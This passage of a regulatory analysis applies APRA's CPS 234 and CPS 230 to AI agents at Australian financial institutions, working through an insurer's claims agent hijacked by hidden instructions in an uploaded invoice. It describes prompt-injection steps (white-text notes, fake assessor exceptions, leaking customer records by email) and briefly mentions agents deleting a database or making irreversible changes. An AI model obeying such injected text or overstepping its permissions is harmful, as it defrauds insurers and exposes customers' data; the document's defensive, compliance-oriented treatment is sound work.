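The remaining option is to have a person approve an action before the agent takes it. In its manual, ASD previously advised institutions to have AI applications flag risky actions for approval, but since September it has advised them to require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides, an attacker who controls it can make it classify a fraudulent payment as routine.

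Approval works only if the employee has better information than the agent supplies. An employee who sees only "Repair approved by assessor, pay $1,400?" has to trust the attacker's words. She needs to see the policy, the invoice and, for an exception, the assessor's entry in the claims system. For changes to bank details, ASD recommends that staff confirm who is asking through an independent channel. The employee would phone the plumber on a number the insurer already had, not one in the agent's message.

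People also get used to approving requests. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users continued past about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, compared with only about a third for Firefox users. Warnings can therefore work, and part of the gap probably reflects how each browser designed them. But many people will click through a warning that seldom turns out to matter.

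Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests from a coding agent are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless. But reviewers become less attentive when they so rarely have reason to refuse.

If the insurer's agent reads 50,000 uploads a year and an employee spends four minutes reviewing each, the reviews take about 3,300 hours, or two full-time jobs. If 50 of those uploads are hostile and 0.2% of the attacks succeed, the agent would request an injected payment about once in ten years. The reviewers would check some 500,000 uploads for every injected payment request, and by then they might well miss it. They would also catch ordinary fraud, which could justify the two salaries, but the insurer should not rely on them to stop prompt injection.

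The case for approval is much stronger for rare, high-stakes actions. A bank that makes three $5 million transfers a day can spend half an hour reviewing each, and the employee knows that a mistake would be serious. Reducing the number of other requests also helps. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that running its coding agent in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do no harm there. An institution can also slip known bad requests into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch, which is one of the few ways to find out whether its approval step works.

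ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that several agents could approve moderately important actions, with a person added for high-stakes ones. The agents should at least run on different models, so that they are less likely to miss the same problems. Approval beforehand matters most for actions that nobody can reverse. In the Australian gym case, an assistant made a change it could not undo, and ASD (2026) then recommended that people review and approve what agents do, particularly where other users are involved.

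### The claims agent, redesigned

The claims agent does the same job every time, so the insurer's programmers can write the plan once instead of having a model produce it. The program opens the claimant's policy, sends the invoice to a quarantined model, and asks for the amount, the date, and the cause of the damage, with the cause chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary code then compares the cause with the policy's exclusions and either pays the claim or passes it to an assessor.

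The model that reads the invoice now has only one of Meta's three properties. It has no tools. The program around it can open policies and make payments, but does not follow instructions in text. It runs under its own identity, with a credential that expires when the claim closes.

The table follows the earlier attack, and its variant aimed at another customer's policy, through the new design.

| Attacker's step | Control | Loss that remains |
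|---|---|---|
| Hide a note in white text | The program reads an image of the visible page | A note in visible text |
| Claim that an assessor allowed an exception | Exceptions count only if they are in the claims database | A false entry by a dishonest assessor |
| Get the exclusion ignored | Ordinary code applies the exclusions | Up to $2,000, if the model reports a false cause |
| Open another customer's policy | The lookup tool opens only the claimant's policy | None by this route |
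| Send stolen data by email | A fixed letter with no free text | None by this route |
| Repeat the attack in 100 invoices | A $20,000 daily cap on automatic payments | Up to $20,000 a day until someone notices |
| Leave a record that shows only the agent's account | A log the program cannot alter, with the source of each value | The original loss, though an investigator can trace it |

These limits make the agent less convenient for the insurer. An assessor has to handle claims that do not fit the fixed list and honest claims above the daily cap. When the insurer changes its policies, programmers have to change the code rather than reword an instruction. An insurer with many unusual products might find that the agent settles too few claims to be worth running.

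The policyholder can still collect $1,400 by getting the model to report that a storm caused the damage, or by forging an invoice that lists a storm as the cause. The insurer can use the same checks against both that it used before it had an agent, such as comparing the date with weather records and phoning the plumber.

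## What CPS 234 requires before an AI system goes live

The insurer redesigned its claims agent to limit its losses, but CPS 234 would have required much of that work anyway. APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 234 Information Security* (2019) does not mention AI and prescribes very few specific controls. It requires security that is "commensurate" with the threats an institution faces and the harm an incident could do, so each institution has to work out how paragraphs 13 to 22 apply to an agent. APRA made the standard in November 2018, and the version on its website in June 2026 has the same duties and cross-references, so the 2019 paragraph numbers still apply.

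### What the standard protects

Paragraph 12 defines information assets to include software and data. The model and the connectors are software. The agent's standing instructions, saved notes and access tokens are information or data. Code written by a coding agent is also software, because the definition does not depend on who or what wrote it.

The duties cover an institution's own information assets, including those that suppliers manage for it. An insurer that uses a supplier's model over the internet would still have most of these duties, although it could argue that the model is not its asset because it does not own it. The invoices and policy records it sends to the model are its assets, as is the harness that acts on the replies.

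The standard defines integrity as "completeness, accuracy and freedom from unauthorised change or usage". For agents, "usage" matters most. When a note in white text causes the claims agent to approve a payment, an outsider has used the insurer's payment system for his own purpose, even if no data leaked and no record changed without permission.

CPS 234 does not define "authorised", but it makes more sense to treat a use as authorised only if the institution permitted it for that purpose. If it were enough that the system allowed the action, a call-centre employee who looked up a celebrity's mortgage out of curiosity would not breach integrity, provided that her account could open the record. On this purpose-based reading, a successful prompt injection compromises information security even if the agent stays within its technical limits, such as an insurer's $2,000 limit on payments from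 the agent's account.

The standard also defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit to compromise information security. A model's tendency to follow injected instructions fits that definition, so an institution that installs an agent knowingly installs a vulnerability and must take account of it.

An agent that deletes a database by mistake causes an incident even without an attacker, because it compromises the database's availability. But if the claims agent reads a genuine invoice and misjudges whether the policy covers the damage, the insurer has mainly an operational problem, which falls under a different standard, CPS 230.

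### The board and the people who answer to it

Paragraph 13 of CPS 234 makes the board "ultimately responsible" for information security. In its guide to the standard, *CPG 234 Information Security* (2019), APRA accepts that boards delegate this work but expects them to set out which matters must come back to them.

The insurer's board could decide how much the claims agent may lose in a day and who can switch it off, without having to read the harness code. It should also ask how often attacks on the agent itself succeeded, because vendors usually present results for the model alone. In its April letter, APRA asked for "clearly defined triggers" for action when AI does not operate as expected. For example, two confirmed injections in a week might trigger a suspension of automatic payments.

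Paragraph 14 requires the institution to define everyone's security responsibilities. In CPG 234, APRA suggests that each information asset have an owner in the part of the business that depends on it most. The claims agent's owner would be someone in claims, who would approve the agent's access and decide when to end it, as a manager does for an employee.

Paragraph 15 requires an institution to have an information security capability that matches the threats it faces, and paragraph 17 requires it to maintain that capability as threats and vulnerabilities change. Capability means the institution's combined resources, skills and controls. A bank can therefore fall short without losing any staff or switching off any control. For example, if coding agents triple the number of software changes and the bank keeps the same reviewers, it has less capacity to review each change.

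Paragraph 17 expressly includes changes that result from the institution's own assets, so there should be a review when an agent is installed or when a supplier replaces the model inside it. External threats also change quickly. According to Insurance Business, APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said in November 2026 that two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated. An institution that judged its defences adequate when the April letter arrived would have had reason to reassess them.

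### Suppliers

If a supplier manages any of an institution's information assets, CPS 234 requires the institution to assess the supplier's security capability (paragraph 16) and evaluate the design of the controls that protect those assets (paragraph 22). According to footnotes to both paragraphs, these duties extend beyond major outsourcing under an older standard, CPS 231. APRA (2023) revoked CPS 231 from 1 July 2025, but the scope of the duties has not changed.

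That breadth matters for AI connectors. A bank would probably not have regarded Salesloft, the maker of the Drift chatbot, as a major supplier, yet Salesloft held tokens that could give access to its customers' Salesforce records. Under paragraph 16, the depth of the assessment depends on the potential consequences of an incident, so even a cheap product needs a thorough assessment if it holds such a token.

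An institution evaluating a supplier under paragraph 22 would ask where the supplier keeps the tokens, when they expire and who can copy them. Asking Salesloft those questions might have revealed that it stored customers' tokens in Drift's cloud environment, but would not have revealed that attackers already had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. An institution should therefore also limit what each token can do.

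CPG 234 lists several ways to evaluate a supplier, including interviews, surveys, certifications and tests of controls. APRA also expects institutions to take reasonable steps to check that a supplier can manage the risks from its own suppliers. For an AI product, these may include the company that made the model and the company that hosts it. APRA acknowledged in April that institutions often lack visibility of suppliers this far up the chain, which limits how well they can assess a model's security.

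An insurer can find out from a supplier's documents who may read stored prompts, how long the supplier keeps them and how much notice it gives before changing the model. It cannot establish from them how well the model resists prompt injection, but it will learn more about this by attacking its own agent in a test environment than from a certificate.

### Classifying the claims agent

Paragraph 20 requires institutions to classify every information asset by criticality and sensitivity. Criticality is the potential impact of losing availability, and sensitivity is the potential impact of losing confidentiality or integrity. The standard does not prescribe a scale. The table gives plausible ratings for the insurer's original claims agent, whose lookup tool could open any policy.

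| Asset | Criticality | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| An uploaded invoice | Low: the customer can send it again | Low: it describes one repair |
| The agent's standing instructions | Medium: the agent cannot work without them | High: one change could affect every claim |
| Policy lookup tool | Medium: assessors would have to search by hand | High: it opens every customer's record |
| Payment tool | Medium: assessors can approve payments, but slowly | High: it moves money |
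| Log of the agent's actions | Low: claims can continue for a time without it | High: it contains customer data and evidence of fraud |

The invoice has the lowest ratings in the table, yet hidden text in it can steer the agent that makes payments. In CPG 234, APRA advises institutions to identify assets that are not important in themselves but "could be used to compromise" important ones. APRA wrote this in 2019 with ordinary computer systems in mind, but the advice fits untrusted content well. A rules file in a project that a programmer downloads also looks minor, but it can steer a coding agent that reads it.

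The insurer may record the whole agent as one asset or list its parts separately. If it records one asset, under APRA's guidance that asset takes the highest rating of any part, which gives the agent medium criticality and high sensitivity. If it lists the parts separately, it has to trace how a weakness in one could expose another. A project team that rated only the model, because the model stores no customer data, would miss most of the risk.

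The redesign lowers the agent's sensitivity. Its lookup tool now opens only the claimant's policy, and a cap limits automatic payments to $20,000 a day. The policy database is just as sensitive as before, but the agent can reach much less of it. Because the controls have to match the rating, restricting access early can also reduce what the insurer must spend on other safeguards.

Ratings can rise again. For example, if the insurer cuts its team of assessors because the agent handles most claims, losing the agent for a day after a storm becomes much more serious. APRA suggests reviewing classifications at least once a year and after any material change. Raising the payment limit from $2,000 to $20,000 would be a material change, even if it took only one line of code.

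### Controls and releases

Paragraph 21 requires timely controls that are commensurate with the vulnerabilities and threats, the asset's criticality and sensitivity, its life-cycle stage, and the potential consequences of an incident. A model that resists more attacks reduces the institution's vulnerability but not the potential consequences. A bank that lets an agent release $5 million transfers could not justify weak payment controls by pointing to a 0.2% attack success rate.

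A pilot is not exempt, because an asset's life runs from planning to disposal. An insurer that tries out an agent on real customers' invoices is already putting their records at risk. In CPG 234, APRA recommends removing sensitive details from production data before using it for tests, and keeping the test environment separate. When the insurer retires the agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and delete its saved notes.

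APRA's 2019 guide already includes some of the controls that AI agents need. APRA recommends that institutions be able to trace every use of an information asset to a person, a device or a piece of software, and that they issue, audit and revoke credentials for software as well as for people. APRA also lists daily transaction limits among its controls for digital services.

APRA's advice on authentication fits agents less well. It recommends stronger checks for high-risk actions such as creating a payee, based on something a person knows, has or is. An agent has no fingerprint or other biometric, and anyone who controls the agent can use a password stored in its harness. The bank would have to send the check to the customer or an employee through a channel the agent can't access.

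For software releases, APRA recommends controls that "prevent personnel from deploying their own software changes to production". Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a new payment screen, reads the code and releases it. The bank should treat the agent's code as hers and have a colleague approve it. APRA says duties are separated to stop one person's actions from compromising security, and although the agent wrote the code, one person requested, approved and released it. A second agent's review may catch mistakes, but it can't replace the colleague's because the programmer would control that agent too.

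Institutions should also test and approve changes to an agent's instructions before release. APRA says they should do this for configuration changes, and an agent's instructions are effectively configuration. An employee may be able to change how the claims agent treats exclusions by editing a paragraph of English rather than code.

### Tools that staff choose or build

APRA suggests in CPG 234 that institutions keep and enforce a register of approved software development tools, while leaving staff free to experiment outside production. For coding agents, the register should specify the version and where staff may obtain it as well as the product name, because the tampered Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace had the right name.

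The freedom to experiment is riskier than it was in 2019. A programmer's laptop may hold credentials that give access to a production system, as in the breach that Google Cloud described. A bank can still allow experiments on machines without such credentials.

The guide also covers software that staff outside the technology department build or configure. Its examples are spreadsheets, local databases and software that users administer. A claims assessor could ask an AI assistant to write a program that reads customers' letters and drafts decisions, or set up a small agent by describing the job in English. The program and the agent are both end-user software, and the agent may run under the assessor's login with all her access.

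APRA recommends that institutions find the software their staff write, classify it and apply their normal controls to anything that is critical or handles sensitive data. In 2019 few assessors could write a program, which kept the number of these tools down. An institution may now have hundreds, and its list will probably be incomplete if it relies on staff to report them.

Some staff paste customer data into outside chatbots. APRA found in April that institutions often relied on written policies to prevent this. CPG 234 had already recommended going further than written policies by blocking and monitoring websites and other ways of sending data out, scanning for unauthorised software, and designing controls that reduce "reliance on individuals". Blocking alone may push staff to use their own phones, so an institution will do better if it also provides an approved tool that is good enough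 for the job. In its letter, APRA commended efforts to encourage experimentation but criticised the weak limits on it.

### New technology and the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The hardest question for an institution is whether to let an agent work on claims or loans at all. In CPG 234, APRA advises authorising a new technology for production only if the industry has broadly agreed on how to secure it, or if the institution's own compensating controls bring the remaining risk within its risk appetite (the amount of risk its board is willing to accept).

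The industry has not reached that agreement on agents. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies wrote that the relevant standards were immature and that the available security tools had gaps. ASD has since added controls for agents to its manual, but these are only a few months old and are not yet settled industry practice. An institution therefore has to rely on its own compensating controls.

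The agencies went further and advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the low-risk limit when it published the guidance. Yet many institutions were already trialling or introducing AI for claims and loans. The advice covers only agents, so it does not apply to a model that only scores an application. It would apply to an agent that sorted loan applications, and even that task would be hard to call non-sensitive, because the agent would read payslips, debts and identity documents.

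The agencies' guidance is not binding, but in August APRA and ASIC listed it among the resources that institutions may consider. An insurer that ignored it and then suffered a loss of the kind it describes would struggle to show that its controls had been commensurate with known threats.

The agencies seem to expect that agents will sometimes do risky work. They recommend human approval for high-impact actions, special credentials for privileged ones, and gradual increases in an agent's access and autonomy. Much of this advice would be pointless if agents only ever did harmless tasks. The agencies also want mechanisms to stop an agent from moving into riskier work by itself, which is consistent with letting people decide to move it there. The advice is best read as a default for now, which an institution may depart from if it can show that its compensating controls are good enough.

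The original claims agent would not meet that test. The redesigned version comes much closer because it limits the money and records an attacker could reach.

It is also barely an agent now, because ordinary code chooses every action and the model only extracts three facts from each invoice. The insurer has given up most of the autonomy that worried the agencies but kept much of the labour saving. The agencies similarly advise organisations to consider other, possibly safer, ways of handling repetitive tasks.

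Loans are harder because a lender cannot reduce a mortgage decision to three facts. One wrongly approved $600,000 mortgage would put as much money at risk as 30 days of payments at the claims agent's cap. A model could extract income and debts from an application and flag missing documents, and a credit officer would then decide with the original documents in front of her. This would save less time than an agent that approves loans, but a lender would find it very difficult to justify such an agent under CPG 234 today.

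APRA also warned in its letter that failing to embrace AI could put institutions at a strategic disadvantage. Unlike the security agencies, APRA has to consider an insurer's financial soundness, and therefore its competitiveness, as well as its security. The August paper listed the agencies' guidance but did not explain how an institution should weigh it against APRA's warning.

### How CPS 230 fits

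CPS 230 is APRA's standard on operational risk. It covers keeping the business running and managing the suppliers it depends on, while CPS 234 covers protecting information. CPS 230 replaced the separate standards on outsourcing and business continuity in July 2025 and, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Not so fast*, has applied to all contracted service providers since 1 July 2026.

CPS 234 and CPS 230 overlap. If a foreign supplier suspends access to the model behind an insurer's claims process, a system becomes unavailable, which falls under CPS 234, and the insurer may be unable to settle claims, which falls under CPS 230. For AI that supports critical operations, APRA expects a credible fallback, such as enough assessors to handle urgent claims by hand.

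In its *Final targeted amendments to CPS 230 Operational Risk Management*, which took effect on 1 July 2026, APRA did not act on a request to streamline the duties in CPS 230 and CPS 234 on supplier oversight, incident management and reporting. It said it would first watch how CPS 230 operated over the next few years. An institution can still assess a supplier once and use the work for both standards, provided the assessment covers the duties in each.

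APRA also relaxed some contract requirements for suppliers with which institutions cannot negotiate, such as central banks and payment systems. Some respondents wanted the same relief for technology and cloud companies because large international suppliers resist special terms. APRA did not extend it, and said that large institutions were winning better terms that spread to the rest of the industry. A small insurer that wants audit rights from a major AI company may have to wait until the big banks obtain them.

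### Whether AI needs its own rules

APRA considers its technology-neutral standards sufficient for now. In *APRA Member Suzanne Smith speech to financial services and ASX sector*, Smith argued that new technology has not changed the basic principles of good risk management. ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise recommend managing AI security within existing frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks.

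The standard's record supports this view. APRA wrote its definition of integrity years before anyone gave an LLM a payment tool, yet the definition covers misuse of such a tool. Specific rules can also become outdated quickly. If APRA had required prompt injection filters in 2024, banks could have complied by installing the kind of classifiers that Nasr and colleagues defeated a year later, and might have felt little need to do more.

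Law firms that advise institutions take the opposite view. Rockman, McQuillen and colleagues (2026), in *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management*, read the letter as a sign that traditional risk frameworks do not suit how AI behaves. The security agencies partly agree, conceding that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, argue that APRA's expectations go "materially beyond" the wording of CPS 234, CPS 230 and the general risk management standard, CPS 220. These firms have an interest in making the letter sound demanding, but readers can check the claim about CPS 234 against the standard's text.

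CPS 234 already covers some of what APRA expects of institutions that use AI. Institutions must know what assets they have to classify them under paragraph 20, so APRA's expectation that they keep an inventory of AI tools adds little. Testing AI-generated code for security is also an ordinary application of the standard. But APRA also expects a person to take part in high-risk decisions, which paragraphs 13 to 22 do not require, and it expects institutions to understand how a supplier's model behaves, while paragraph 22 covers only the supplier's security controls. To enforce these last two expectations under CPS 234, APRA would have to show that an institution's security was inadequate without them. Otherwise it would need to rely on another standard.

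General wording also creates uncertainty for institutions that are trying to comply. A small insurer cannot tell from paragraph 21 whether a daily cap and a restricted lookup tool are enough. It may spend far too much or far too little on controls, and will not find out which until APRA examines it.

Updating CPG 234 would address much of this without a new binding standard. APRA still listed the June 2019 edition as current in June 2026. A new edition could name the controls that APRA accepts for agents and explain how the low-risk advice applies to claims and loans. Institutions with a better method could depart from it, and APRA could revise it as attacks change. APRA has said it will consider whether further policy action is needed. Cueto (2026) reports in *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* that APRA's August corporate plan includes more scrutiny of AI governance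 but also a commitment to keep the overall regulatory burden broadly flat. That commitment makes new guidance more likely than a separate AI standard.

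## Testing, incident notification and enforcement under CPS 234

Paragraphs 23 to 36 of CPS 234 require the insurer to keep checking that its controls work once the claims agent is live, respond when they fail, and tell APRA about serious failures. The most detailed public account of an institution failing to meet these duties concerns Bendigo and Adelaide Bank (Bendigo Bank), Australia's sixth-largest bank, and does not involve AI. In March 2023, an attacker got into about 257 accounts at the bank. The bank admitted its failures in APRA's *Statement of Agreed Facts and Admissions* (2026), a joint court document.

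### The duty to test

Paragraph 27 requires a systematic programme for testing security controls. The type and frequency of the tests must suit how fast threats and vulnerabilities change, how critical and sensitive the asset is, the possible consequences of an incident, the asset's exposure to environments where the institution cannot enforce its security policies, and how much and how often the asset changes. In CPG 234, APRA recommends testing enough controls at least once a year to confirm that they still work, and testing those that protect exposed assets throughout the year. APRA counts connections to customers and service providers as exposure. The claims agent reads customers' uploads, so testing its controls only once a year would fall short of that advice.

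In June 2020, a security firm tested a login system used by Alliance Bank, a network of former credit unions that Bendigo Bank ran on separate software. The firm found that customers could choose passwords such as "password1", and that error messages revealed which member numbers were real. Staff recorded the findings in a tracking tool but did not send them to senior management or to the manager who owned the system. Nobody ran a similar test on the rest of the network. At the time of the attack, almost three years later, 1,598 accounts still had the password "123456".

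Paragraph 29 requires an institution to report test results to the board or senior management if they reveal deficiencies it cannot fix in time. Paragraph 31 requires it to review the testing programme at least once a year and after any material change to its assets or business environment. An attacker had tried to exploit the same weaknesses in October 2022 without getting into any accounts. APRA and the bank agreed that this was a material change, but the bank did not review its login controls.

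One test was enough to find the weak passwords because they stayed the same from 2020 to 2023. An AI agent needs repeated testing because it may refuse a doctored invoice on one run and pay it on the next, and its supplier may replace the model a month after a test.

### What a clean result proves

If a tester sends the claims agent 100 doctored invoices, and the attack success rate is the 0.2% measured against Opus 5, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The insurer will therefore probably see a clean result even if an attacker can hijack the agent.

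The rule of three gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. As with repeated attempts, n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

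| Tests without a successful attack | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The insurer needs about 3,000 tests without a successful attack to show that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If one of the 3,000 attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 0.16%, and the insurer would then need about 4,700 tests in total, with no further successes, to bring it back to 0.1%.

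Requiring a clean run can also fail an agent that is well within the limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 tests without a success only 22% of the time. Staff might be tempted to repeat the test until one run was clean, which would prove very little. APRA advises institutions to define in advance what counts as success and when to test again. For an agent, that means fixing the number of tests and permitted successes before anyone sees a result.

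The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real attacks. Running 30 doctored invoices 100 times each produces 3,000 results, but they reveal little about how the agent would handle a 31st invoice. An adaptive attacker looks for text that the testers did not try, as Nasr and colleagues did. Three thousand tests without a successful attack are therefore good evidence about attackers who reuse known texts, but much weaker evidence about a skilled attacker who studies the agent.

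### A workable programme

The insurer can get firmer answers by testing what happens after an attack succeeds. Testers replace the model with a short program that outputs the worst requests they can think of, such as a payment to a stranger or a search for another customer's policy, and see which ones the harness allows. This does not take thousands of runs, because the harness is ordinary code. The approach fits the "assumed breach" principle in APRA's CPG 234, which is to design detection and response as if preventive controls had already failed.

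A programme for the claims agent could look like this:

| What to test | How | When |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the harness and payment system | Replace the model with a program that makes harmful requests | After every change to the code or permissions |
| Resistance to known attacks | Run at least 3,000 varied attacks on the whole agent, in a test environment | Before launch and before any change of model or instructions |
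| Unannounced changes by the supplier | Run 100 attacks and compare the result with earlier days | Daily |
| Resistance to adaptive attacks | Give specialists full details of the defences and several weeks | Once a year and after a redesign |
| Ability to stop the agent | Stage an incident and time the response | Once a year and after staff changes |

The daily test is too small to measure a low success rate, but it can reveal a large change. At a 0.2% success rate, the insurer would expect one success every five days. If a new model raised the rate to 5%, the insurer would expect five a day. The insurer should also ask the supplier to provide a fixed version of the model and give notice before withdrawing it, since APRA found that contracts often had few provisions covering model updates.

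Paragraph 30 requires testers to be skilled and functionally independent. APRA interprets independence to include having no operational responsibility for the controls being tested. The claims agent's developers should run their own tests, but another team or an outside firm must run the tests that count towards paragraph 27. That team may use a model to write attacks, provided someone independent chooses the goals and judges the results. A specialist in website security may need training to test an agent, because an attack on one can look like an ordinary business letter.

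Under paragraph 28, an institution that relies on a supplier's testing must assess whether the type and frequency of that testing are adequate. A model developer's published results do not cover the insurer's lookup tool, which the developer has never seen. Bendigo Bank received annual assurance reports from the company that hosted its Alliance Bank systems, but none covered the controls on customer logins.

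### Internal audit

Paragraph 32 requires internal audit to review how well security controls are designed and operate, including controls that suppliers maintain. Paragraph 33 requires the reviewers to have the right skills. Paragraph 34 requires internal audit to assess a supplier's assurance before relying on it if an incident could materially affect the institution or its customers.

Auditors traditionally check a small sample of transactions, but a sample that small will probably miss hostile documents. If 50 of the 50,000 documents the agent reads in a year are hostile, a random sample of 25 has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one. Internal audit would learn more by examining the testing programme. It could rerun some of the attacks, check that the tested version is the one in use, and follow each serious finding until someone fixes it. Following up findings this way could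 have uncovered the forgotten ones from 2020 at Bendigo Bank.

Outside reviewers can miss the main risk too. In 2022, an accounting firm reviewed controls over the Alliance Bank software by examining existing documents about back-end operations, but customer logins were outside its scope. Auditors of the claims agent could make the same mistake if they reviewed access to the servers but didn't check what happens when the agent reads a hostile invoice.

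### Detecting an attack and stopping the agent

Paragraph 23 requires robust mechanisms to detect and respond to incidents in a timely manner. Bendigo Bank did not monitor Alliance Bank for unusual login activity. It learned of both attacks after customers contacted it, by which time the second had been running for about four days.

CPS 234 does not list what to log, but APRA recommends logs that help investigators and preserve evidence, alerts when activity exceeds a set threshold, and closer monitoring of privileged accounts. ASD's advice to record tool calls and outputs covers much of what an agent's logs need. The insurer should also record the versions of the model, instructions and harness behind each decision, the full context the model received, and any requests the harness blocked. The insurer cannot reconstruct these records later by processing the invoice again, because the model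 may respond differently.

The refused requests are especially useful for detection. The claims agent does not need another customer's policy to settle a burst-pipe claim, so even one request for it should trigger an alert to a person, even if the harness blocks the request.

Paragraph 24 requires response plans for incidents that the institution considers plausible. After APRA's April letter, an institution with an agent could hardly leave out prompt injection. The plans must cover every stage from detection to the review afterwards, and include how to inform the board and others responsible (paragraph 25). For the claims agent, the main steps could be:

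1. Cancel the agent's credentials in the payment, policy and email systems. Closing the agent's program would not stop a thief who had copied its token.
2. Hold any payments and emails that are waiting to go out, and send new claims to assessors.
3. Copy the logs, saved notes and hostile document before anyone cleans up.
4. Search earlier claims for similar text, and check every action the agent took after reading it.
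5. Remove poisoned notes, fix the control that failed, and repeat the relevant tests before restarting.

The plan should name the people who may take the first step without asking permission, including at night. Paragraph 26 requires the insurer to review and test the plan every year. A staged incident could reveal that the only employee able to cancel the payment credential is on holiday, or that the insurer no longer has enough assessors to take over the claims.

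### A notification timeline

Suppose the insurer still runs the original claims agent, with a lookup tool that can open any policy and an email tool that accepts free text. Over a weekend, a doctored invoice causes the agent to email 40 customers' records to a fraudster.

| Time | What happens | Effect under CPS 234 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 20:00 | The records leave, and the system sends an alert that nobody reads | The insurer has an incident but arguably does not know it |
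| Monday, 9:00 | An analyst confirms that customer records were emailed out | The 72 hours begin |
| Monday, 9:20 | Staff cancel the agent's credentials | The response plan is under way |
| Monday afternoon | The insurer tells APRA what it knows so far | This meets the duty to notify as soon as possible |
| Wednesday, 15:00 | The insurer concludes that a safer lookup tool will take four months | The 10 business days begin, if the weakness is material |
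| Thursday, 9:00 | | Final deadline for the incident (paragraph 35) |
| Wednesday, two weeks later | | Final deadline for the weakness (paragraph 36), if there are no public holidays |

The 72 hours include nights and weekends, so an insurer that learned of the leak at 9:00 on a Friday would have until 9:00 on Monday. Both paragraphs require the institution to notify APRA as soon as possible, and the deadline is only the outer limit. APRA expects a notice even when the institution has incomplete information, so the insurer should not wait until it has identified all 40 customers.

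APRA originally proposed that institutions notify it of incidents within 24 hours and of weaknesses within five business days. According to APRA's *Information security* (2018), its response to consultation on the draft standard, institutions objected that they might not discover an incident within 24 hours. APRA extended both deadlines and counted the incident deadline from when an institution "becomes aware" of an incident, not from when it experiences one.

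It is therefore arguable whether Saturday's unread alert made the insurer aware of the incident. If it did, the deadline is 20:00 on Tuesday. The better reading is that an insurer becomes aware only when a person knows, but an insurer that left alerts unread all weekend would then have to defend its detection mechanisms under paragraph 23. A supplier could also cause a delay as long as OpenAI's over the Medicare portal, so contracts need a deadline for suppliers to report incidents.

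An institution must notify APRA of any incident that materially affected, or could have materially affected, the institution or its customers' interests. If an attack leaks only forty of a large insurer's records but could have reached every policy, the insurer should treat it as material. Institutions must also tell APRA about any incident notified to another regulator, in Australia or abroad, however small.

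The insurer may avoid the second notice if it keeps the agent switched off until the new lookup tool is ready, because it can then argue that it dealt with the weakness in time. It could not argue this if it restarted the agent with the old tool.

Bendigo Bank notified APRA of the March 2023 attack the day after discovering it. It reported a material control weakness on 24 March, more than 10 business days after discovering the attack. That report was not necessarily late, because the 10-business-day deadline runs from when an institution becomes aware of the weakness.

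### Whether a blocked injection is an incident

CPS 234 defines an incident as an "actual or potential compromise of information security". If the claims agent reads a hostile invoice and the harness blocks the payment, the insurer loses nothing, but it is unclear whether the event counts as a potential compromise.

The wording of CPS 234 gives some support for treating a near miss as an information security incident. An attack that nearly worked had the potential to work, and paragraph 35 also covers incidents that only "had the potential" to do material harm. APRA wants early warning, and an attack that fails against one insurer may succeed against another the next day. Bendigo Bank also set a partial precedent when it notified APRA of the October 2022 attack, even though the attacker did not get into any accounts.

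The argument against treating a blocked attack as an incident rests on CPG 234. APRA explains there that "potential" reflects how institutions usually find incidents, which is by noticing an event and then investigating whether it was a real compromise. On that reading, a blocked attack stops being a potential compromise once the insurer has confirmed the block. The guide's sample metrics for boards also list stopped malware and blocked connections as events before a compromise. If every blocked attack were an incident, every phishing email caught by a spam filter would be one too. The Bendigo precedent gives little support for counting blocked attacks, because the October attack locked thousands of customers out of their accounts, which was an actual loss of availability.

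The narrower reading is more convincing when a filter rejects the invoice before the model reads it than when the model follows the hidden note and only the harness stops the payment. In the second case, an outsider has compromised the agent's integrity by using it for his own purpose, and the insurer should record and investigate this as an incident. Whether it must also notify APRA depends on whether the incident is material. A blocked $1,400 payment would not normally require notification, but a blocked request for thousands of customer records might, especially if only one control stopped it.

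### Whether lasting susceptibility is a notifiable weakness

Paragraph 36 requires an institution to notify APRA within 10 business days of learning of a material control weakness that it does not expect to fix in a timely manner. ASD says prompt injection cannot be fixed, so a literal reading suggests that every institution with an agent should notify APRA. One argument for this reading is that APRA would then know which institutions run agents and what they rely on to contain them.

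But the standard distinguishes assets from controls. A vulnerability can be a weakness in either, while paragraph 36 covers only weaknesses in controls. The model is an asset, and its tendency to follow hostile text is a known property that controls have to contain. Banks also need controls for the risk that employees will believe a convincing phishing email, but they do not notify APRA of that risk. In its 2018 paper, APRA said it wanted to hear about weaknesses that might point to broader problems, such as tests finding several key controls missing or ineffective. Hundreds of identical notices about language models would not help it find such weaknesses.

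The answer should depend on which controls the institution relies on. The original claims agent relies on the model to ignore instructions in invoices, so the model's resistance to them is a control over customer records. If tests show that this control fails and nothing else protects those records, the insurer has a material weakness to report. In the redesigned version, the model is just as easy to fool, but other controls protect the records and limit payments, so the remaining weakness is probably not material.

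An institution that is unsure can raise the matter informally. In its April letter, APRA encouraged institutions to contact its non-financial risk team early about unexpected or heightened AI risks. Such contact would not replace any notice due under paragraph 36.

### How APRA has enforced the standard

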